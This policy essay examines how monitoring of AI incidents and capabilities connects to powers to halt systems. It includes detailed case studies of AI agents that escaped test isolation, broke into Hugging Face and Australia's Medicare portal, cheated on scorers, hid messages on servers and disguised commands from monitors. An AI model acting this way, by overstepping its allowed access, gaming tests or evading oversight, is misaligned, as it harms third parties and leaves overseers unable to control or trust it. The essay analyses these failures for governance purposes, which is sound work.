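# Connecting bodies that monitor AI incidents and capabilities to powers to act

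## How monitoring is connected to powers to act

Monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means the organised collection of information about the harm that AI systems cause and what AI models can do. Non-profit databases, an intergovernmental organisation, government institutes and private testers do some of this work, but most of them can do little more than publish their findings. A response power is a defined authority to ask, recommend, require or halt based on what monitoring finds. Where such powers exist, they usually belong to other bodies. Connecting monitoring to response powers requires rules about who must act when a danger is found, how soon, by what means and subject to what checks.

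### Who monitors incidents and capabilities

Incident monitoring deals with events that have already happened. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, though some definitions also include events that nearly did. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Its editors attach public documents about an event to a numbered record and write a short neutral summary. They do not decide whether the reports are true. The governing principle in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) is that the records hold publicly documented allegations and must be worded to make that clear.

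The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a second large collection, gathered mostly by software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of AI-related stories, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The OECD does not verify the articles and expects them to cover only part of what happens. Both collections are growing. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 the year before, and that the OECD's monthly count was 435 at the start of 2026. Wider use of AI and closer press attention would both raise these numbers, so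 they are a poor measure of whether the systems themselves have become more dangerous.

Capability monitoring is the repeated testing of what AI models can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes voluntary agreements under which leading developers let government institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the American agreements to August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed; by May 2026 the government had extended them to Microsoft, Google and xAI. Private evaluators also test models, and one of them, METR, investigates incidents as well. In August 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research published an account of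 how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. All of these testers depend heavily on the access that developers choose to give them.

### Incidents and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Whether it counts as an incident depends on the definition. Under the OECD's definition, set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an AI system's development, use or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health; to the running of critical infrastructure; to human rights, or rights protected by labour, intellectual property and similar laws; or to property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm, expressly including near misses, are "AI hazards" instead. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, includes "near harm" among its incidents, meaning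 that the system helped create a chain of events that could easily have hurt someone, but something independent of the system broke the chain.

If a factory robot begins to move dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition but a hazard under the OECD's. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, Atherton and McGregor would usually leave the event out, because a built-in safeguard worked. An official who looked only at OECD incidents would therefore learn of neither event, and one who relied on the AI Incident Database would probably learn only of the first, although the fault in the robot may be the same in both.

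This matters because in other fields near misses far outnumber injuries. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. For that reason, they include near misses in their working definition. Yet Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. Legislators have tended to go narrower still. In the European Union and California, the duty to report covers short lists of grave events.

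The same problem arises inside companies. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, took over a dormant German wiki site and used it as a message board. Company officials knew but did not disclose it. After Reuters broke the story, OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The company also complained that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such unintended behaviour, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) records. The lack of a standard may not fully explain the company's silence, since executives were also dealing with the fallout from a much worse breach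 at the time. But it gave the company a reason for silence that no outsider could test. OpenAI has since drawn up a framework for disclosing such cases.

### From publishing to halting

Response powers differ in how much freedom they leave the party they are used on. The weakest is the power to publish, which does not by itself oblige anyone to reply. Both large incident collections rely on it, and it seems to prompt little response. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found 48, about 5%, with reports tagged as responses. Editors may miss responses, so the true share could well be higher.

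The next power is to request information, and requests can be voluntary or binding. Stein and colleagues point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which uses both. Payment companies voluntarily supply it with aggregated data, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary requests are quicker to arrange, but the companies that supply the most information may not be typical of the rest.

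A monitoring body may also make recommendations. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and has no regulatory authority, which Wei and Heim count among the reasons companies cooperate with it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has proposed a similar independent board for AI, which would look for the root causes of significant incidents and issue safety recommendations. In a stronger version, the recipient may still refuse a recommendation but must say so by a fixed date and give reasons, which at least lets others examine the refusal.

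An order to correct requires the operator to fix a fault but lets the system keep running. Under South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, the responsible minister may order an operator to stop or correct a violation after an investigation has found one. An order to restrict or halt stops some or all of the system's operation, whether by cutting off certain users, disabling a function or closing the service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used this kind of power in 2021 when it suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars.

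The strongest powers available may not suit every monitoring body. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and argue that learning from mistakes and holding people to account usually call for opposite designs, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. Aviation is the standard example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handed its voluntary reporting system to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the reporters' identities, and the FAA can use the reports to punish people only in exceptional cases. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The design does not automatically work in other industries. When the railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

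Other evidence supports linking monitoring to powers to act. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general, who can prosecute, cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Stein and colleagues conclude from medicines, health care and transport that monitoring does more good when it feeds into a follow-up process. One way to keep both benefits is to have one body collect information and another act on it. That arrangement needs a designed process for escalation, which means passing a case to a body with greater powers or moving to a stronger measure.

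### The seven parts of a working connection

The design has seven parts. It begins with a *signal*, such as an incident report, a near miss or a test result. The *trigger* is the stated condition under which a signal requires a response. A named *decision-maker* must then choose what to do within a *deadline*, which may also limit the time allowed for compliance. The *measure* is what the decision-maker requests or orders. *Review* lets those affected contest the decision and requires the decision-maker to reconsider it. The *end condition* states what someone must show before a restriction ends.

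Suppose a company sells pharmacies an AI agent that reads scanned prescriptions and approves repeat orders. The agent misses a decimal point and approves a blood thinner at ten times the right dose, but a pharmacist notices before anyone is harmed and tells the medicines regulator. Within a week, two other pharmacies report the same error. These reports are the signal. The regulator opens a case after one injury or three similar reports in thirty days, so the trigger has been met. The case goes to a duty officer, the decision-maker, who has 48 hours to act, including 24 in which the company may comment. The officer orders the company to switch off automatic approval of scanned prescriptions. This measure is a restriction rather than a complete halt, because the rest of the agent keeps running while pharmacists check scanned prescriptions by hand. The company may challenge the order before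 an independent panel, and the officer must reconsider it after sixty days whether or not the company does so. To have the function restored, the company must run the repaired agent on 5,000 archived prescriptions in front of an outside tester without a single dosing error.

If the regulator had counted only actual harm, it would have had no usable signal until a patient was injured. The trigger is just as easy to get wrong. Some of the state breach laws that Kesari studied exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the encryption key had been stolen too. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. With AI, officials may also have to choose between acting on limited information and waiting for conclusive data that may come too late to prevent the harm, as Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé explain in the OECD's *How can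 policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026). When a government sets a trigger, it decides in advance whether it would rather risk acting on weak evidence or acting too late. In the pharmacy case, three near misses were enough for a narrow restriction, but a ban on the whole product might reasonably require more.

An older Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, shows what can go wrong when a law doesn't name a specific decision-maker. It lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this could work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated institution supports it.

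Perez's own theory of stopping has four dimensions: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The first is a useful addition to the seven parts, because even a well-drafted order achieves nothing if no one has built the means to carry it out.

### How often harmful systems are stopped

Perez has also tried to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice, using about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded each incident under instructions that Perez had fixed beforehand. Excluding the 187 incidents in which the AI system was not central to the harm left 1,213. For these, the models recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements between the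 models under a set procedure.

No stop occurred in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%. A withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. For example, in 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The study counts this as a case without a stop, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from private decisions such as a developer's withdrawal of a product, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts and 34 from platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, the "kill switch" of popular discussion.

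The coding of what might have happened bears more directly on response powers. A stop was possible in principle in every incident. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an available means and did not. In the other 632, something necessary for a stop did not exist. For 506 of these, the missing piece was legal or institutional authority to compel or carry out a stop that was already technically available; for 126, it was technology. Perez illustrates the legal gap with COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Its inaccuracy and racial skew were public knowledge, but no institution existed to suspend it.

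The proportions vary sharply with the kind of harm. Authority was the missing element in 92% of the economic cases, 90% of the societal ones and 83% of the informational ones, but in only 20% of the cases of physical harm. The proportions also vary with the system's autonomy. Perez distinguishes non-agentic tools, assistive systems that support a human decision, and agentic systems that pursue a goal over several steps with limited supervision.

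| Type of system | Incidents | Share with a stop | Possible but absent stops that lacked legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 of 538 (87%) |
| Assistive | 210 | 23% | 34 of 59 (58%) |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 of 35 (14%) |

A new statutory power to halt would thus address most of the gaps that Perez found for biased scoring or online fraud, but few of those for a robot that cannot sense the person in front of it. Agentic systems are stopped most often, yet the technical means are usually missing for them. Perez leaves open whether they are stopped more often because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Another possible explanation is that many are vehicles, which often run under permits that an agency can suspend. Among the 30 agentic incidents with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only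 6 software agents, so the figures provide little evidence about the software agents that now cause most concern.

Perez acknowledges other weaknesses in the study. The database consists of reported incidents, is biased towards recent and visible ones, and is less likely to include cases where a stop quietly prevented harm. The 80% is therefore not a rate for AI systems at large. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models' codings of what had stopped the system matched in about 80% of incidents, but their codings of whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60%. Their coding of autonomy was less reliable than their coding of stops, which weakens the last two columns of the table in particular. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder incidents where the codings matched, and changed the coding of five.

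The finding about missing authority is the most open to challenge because it depends on a coding convention. Perez classified harm from AI-generated content that spreads across platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that the law lacked a duty and a remedy that works across borders. But according to the coding instructions, nobody can reliably screen such content in advance either, and a reader who gives that more weight would reclassify many cases as technical gaps. It is hard to tell from the published totals how much this would change the finding. If all informational harms are excluded, authority is still what is missing in 270 of the remaining 346 cases (78%). This is only partly reassuring, because content harms also appear among the economic and societal cases.

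Perez then surveyed 40 statutes, executive measures, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks that govern AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop, to order a stop or to build in the capacity for one. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures on generative and human-like AI services, the two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other 33 either do not address halting or do so without legal force. The survey excludes laws such as vehicle codes, which cover older activities that now involve AI, so it understates what agencies can do in some sectors, most obviously driverless cars.

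Even the seven are incomplete. Only three of them, the AI Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law, apply to an AI system while it is operating. California's act sets a 96-hour deadline, but only for revoking the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Vietnam's law comes closest to a full connection because it specifies a trigger, a decision-maker and a choice of measures. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who may also require a suspension, recall or reassessment. None of the 40 instruments fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may start again.

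## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had received several warnings in the preceding weeks, but nobody outside the company knew how its agents were behaving. Most of the facts come from two reports dated 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research.

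### Warnings inside the company

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software and turn it into a working attack. To see the models' full ability, the company had switched off some safeguards and relied instead on isolation, under which the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but those that did most of the damage ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

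The trouble had begun in May, during training, when agents started leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. By the end of the month, one OpenAI team had seen both the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, heavy agent traffic knocked the server out. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had used. The tests resumed the next day.

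OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw, as is customary, but such a notice does not cover the behaviour of the agents that exploited it. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Only OpenAI's own staff could have ordered a stop. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, which suggests that neither was clear in June. It also says that responders had identified the message board eight days before 5 July, but the leaders in charge that day did not know about it.

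### From the attack to the disclosure of 21 July

By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that used it and more than 70,000 messages and files posted there by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Others declined, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical". Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Nobody at OpenAI noticed. The company had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests.

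Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week through its own AI-assisted monitoring. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but says the company did not know which model was behind it. When its staff tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used a model they could run on their own machines.

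Hugging Face also undertook to contact any partners or customers whose data the agents had reached. It thus took on the usual duties of a breached company, while OpenAI did not yet know that it had anything to report. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them at their source. Perez points out that a private firm's defences stopped the breach, and that no law or institution for governing AI played a part.

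OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert revealed agents attacking OpenAI's research network. Responders investigating it on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. Four days after Hugging Face's announcement, the two companies had established that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*.

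OpenAI took more than a week to stop everything. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the prototype. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family and shut that down too. OpenAI had complete authority over these computers, so a regulator with the power to halt the work would probably have met the same delay. The company later paused some of its training, and it is now building tools that can stop tests of a given kind everywhere at once.

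The attack on Hugging Face was over before any public authority could have heard that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, and OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office. Whether EU law required OpenAI to do so is disputed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, while Fischer and Presta consider the matter unclear. Californian officials said the breach fell below their state's reporting threshold.

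### What the outside investigation added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI set the terms. The three researchers worked at its offices for six days over three visits and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note a removal.

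METR and Redwood's main correction was that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI had first said that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack. A company that believed OpenAI's first account might simply hide the answers better without addressing the cause.

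The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's network, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it, so OpenAI has given the only account of the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The researchers also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgements in drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings.

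OpenAI reports that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. However, OpenAI ran the software on an incident it already understood, which is easier than catching an unfamiliar one. The more important change may be a new rule that requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The rule sets out when responders must act, how quickly and what they must do, but it is a company rule that OpenAI can change.

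### The Medicare breach and Australia's response

The Hugging Face breach prompted a wider review at OpenAI, which found an earlier breach, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. On 19 June, during an internal test, an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It read non-public files and wrote a test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, noticed the breach at the time.

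Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for public tips, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the company gave formal notice. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time.

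OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell the agency. The government then took nine days to inform its own senior offices. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, and later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. A short reporting deadline would have removed most of that delay, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner or the government inform its senior offices faster.

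Australia already required firms to disclose intrusions within 72 hours, as TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) notes, but the rule did not cover a developer whose agent intruded on someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. Whether the breach was a crime remains untested. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the breach broke no current law, but also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

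The breach changed Australian policy quickly. According to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, in December 2025 the government had dropped its plans for mandatory AI rules and announced an AI Safety Institute that could advise but had no statutory powers. On 10 November 2026 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised a law in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a new regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government rapidly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Companies that report in time can expect some protection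 from penalties, but ministers have not yet said what the deadline would be.

The plan therefore includes powers, backed by fines, to require reports, access for testers and compliance with safety duties. The published descriptions include no power to order a company to stop a test or withdraw a model, though the bill could still add one. If the regulator had existed in June, it could have punished OpenAI for the late notice, but it could not have interrupted the agent, because nobody knew what the agent had done.

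### How such breaches become known

Other companies had similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. British government testers reported a separate incident involving Claude. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public only after almost two months, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

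The public learned of these events from a victim, the developers, government testers and a newspaper's enquiry. None of the cases came to light through a reporting law. The Medicare breach came to light only because OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs. If a company's duty to report begins when it discovers a breach, the duty gives it no reason to carry out such a search, and possibly a reason to avoid one.

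### Testing GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September 2026 by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI, uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for stronger reporting laws and makes seven recommendations.

The first recommendation would make companies report near misses. The alert of 27 June and the server seizure discovered on 5 July would probably both count, since agents had got past internal controls but had not yet done any known harm to outsiders. Whether a report would have helped depends on the deadline. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents, so the first report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, and the second on 20 July, when OpenAI had already traced the breach to itself. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from 2027. That deadline would have fallen on 30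 June and 8 July, before the agents ran any code on Hugging Face's servers. Even then, the recipient would have needed the expertise to see the danger and the authority to act, and none of the seven recommendations would give anyone the power to halt a test. OpenAI's staff might also have failed to report an alert that they had judged too minor to stop a run.

Kara would also extend reporting to training, evaluation and internal use. This would not have prevented anything on its own, but the first recommendation depends on it in this case, because the warnings arose in training and testing and the main model was a prototype that no customer used. Rules that applied only to products on sale would not have covered either the Hugging Face or the Medicare breach.

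More reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer would have helped. If Hugging Face had known at once whose agents it was fighting, it could have called OpenAI several days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face was almost over by then, but an early call might have stopped the agents from attacking OpenAI's own network and taking control of part of it between 13 and 19 July. But these agents used stolen credentials and routed their traffic through other companies' services, so an identifying mark would have to survive an agent's attempts to hide.

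Kara's recommendation on repairs comes closest to addressing the decision that mattered most, which was to restart the tests. Kara wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, and wants someone to check that they carry out the plan and share the lessons with other companies. In early July, OpenAI closed the known flaw and restarted its tests within two days. The agents found another way onto the internet on the first day after the restart. An outside reviewer might have asked whether agents that had seized a server once would try again by another route. But the recommendation covers following up on repairs, not approving a restart, and two days leave little time for follow-up. To change the outcome, it would need to require the tests to stay off until OpenAI had shown that the isolation held.

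Independent investigation and data preservation would have come too late to affect the breach, but they would have helped people learn more from it. A compulsory investigation could have covered the training incidents and the decision of 27 June. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, to test the effect of removing parts of that data.

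OpenAI kept the storage of the server it took down in July, but METR and Redwood still lacked some of the agents' messages. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only in mid-August. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR and Redwood evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. A preservation rule should therefore cover both the transcripts and logs that agents cannot edit.

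Safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some penalties, would probably have changed little in the Hugging Face case. Before 20 July, OpenAI had not recognised what its agents had done, so fear of punishment does not explain its silence. Protection might have mattered more in the Medicare case, where the company knew of the breach for about a month and chose to finish checking before reporting it.

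### The case against wider reporting

Reporting more events would take up engineers' time when they have least to spare. The records of this one incident were so long that METR and Redwood had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. If the law required a full explanation within three days, companies would either divert people from containing the damage or send in guesses. The usual solution is to require a short first notice and allow more time for the explanation. Hugging Face published its account within days, before it knew who had attacked it, and OpenAI accepted in its apology to Australia that sharing preliminary findings would have been better than waiting a month.

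A harder problem is that a regulator could receive too many reports. Models often cheat on tests, and OpenAI observes that it is difficult in training to separate cheating from useful shortcuts. A regulator that received every instance could easily overlook the important one. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice a single accurate email. A narrower reporting trigger would help. It could cover agents that leave their test environment, use other people's credentials or take over a shared server, and exclude ordinary cheating. OpenAI is drawing up severity levels of this kind for its own staff. A narrow trigger will still miss some early signs, and might well have missed the notes that agents left on a server in May.

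Reports can also help attackers if they describe unrepaired flaws. Existing security practice offers a workable model, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker and the authorities in confidence and publishes after the repair. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw seven weeks before its technical report appeared, and the report withholds the name of one affected company. However, confidentiality also limits scrutiny. Albanese cited national security as the reason for withholding Australia's full review, so outsiders cannot check whether its 18 recommendations follow from its findings.

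Finally, compulsion may make people less candid. Voluntary access can also reduce candour, because investigators who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to soften their account, as METR's worry about deterring future invitations shows. A legal right of entry would remove that reason but might make company staff more guarded. Kara proposes piloting safe harbours before relying on them. That caution seems justified, because few companies joined when the American railways copied aviation's protected reporting system.

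## Capability thresholds and outside evaluators at AI companies

A company can decide how it will respond to a dangerous capability before any of its models has one. It usually does this through an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if tests show that a model can do a stated dangerous thing, even if nobody has been harmed. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares the early commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases unfinished and improves as problems appear. On that view, a vague threshold is tolerable at first, and critics should ask how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the questions it left open. OpenAI faced these questions in August 2026, when one of its models seemed to have crossed the company's highest threshold.

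### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each field has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches "High". If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

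In the cyber field, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written the standards. Another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but the framework gives detailed examples only for the High level. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, it still described the revision as future work.

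Under its framework, OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Preset scores on automated tests suggest that a model may have crossed one, but the finding rests on a judgement of all the evidence. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group's participation. The board may reverse the decision. The framework sets no deadline, and outsiders take part only if OpenAI invites them.

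OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause makes commercial sense, but it allows a competitor's conduct to weaken the commitment.

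### What happened with Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue. It also extended its monitoring of the model's written reasoning to all uses of Astra as an agent. OpenAI told Axios that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

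OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that some training and evaluation of Astra already met the new requirements. A "significant number" of other jobs remained paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The company was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

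OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates this first pause to July, before the finding about Astra. The breach therefore seems to have caused the summer's broadest pause, while the capability threshold led to a more selective one.

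The framework's text supports two readings of whether OpenAI kept its promise. Some of Astra's training continued, so the company did not "halt further development" in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI could argue that the halt was to last only until it had specified suitable standards, and that its stricter security requirements were those standards. Nobody outside the company has the authority to decide which reading is correct.

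Some outside experts thought OpenAI had crossed the Critical threshold even earlier. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports their argument that the agents in the Hugging Face breach may have met the second Critical condition, because they devised a new attack on a defended target without human guidance. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. If the experts were right, the trigger failed because OpenAI's tests missed a capability that its models then used against a real company.

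OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer once its browser opened a web page.

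The same announcement, made four days after OpenAI restarted the large training run, declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Tests supported this judgment. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a test of attempts to bypass its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face breach and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI planned to at first give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

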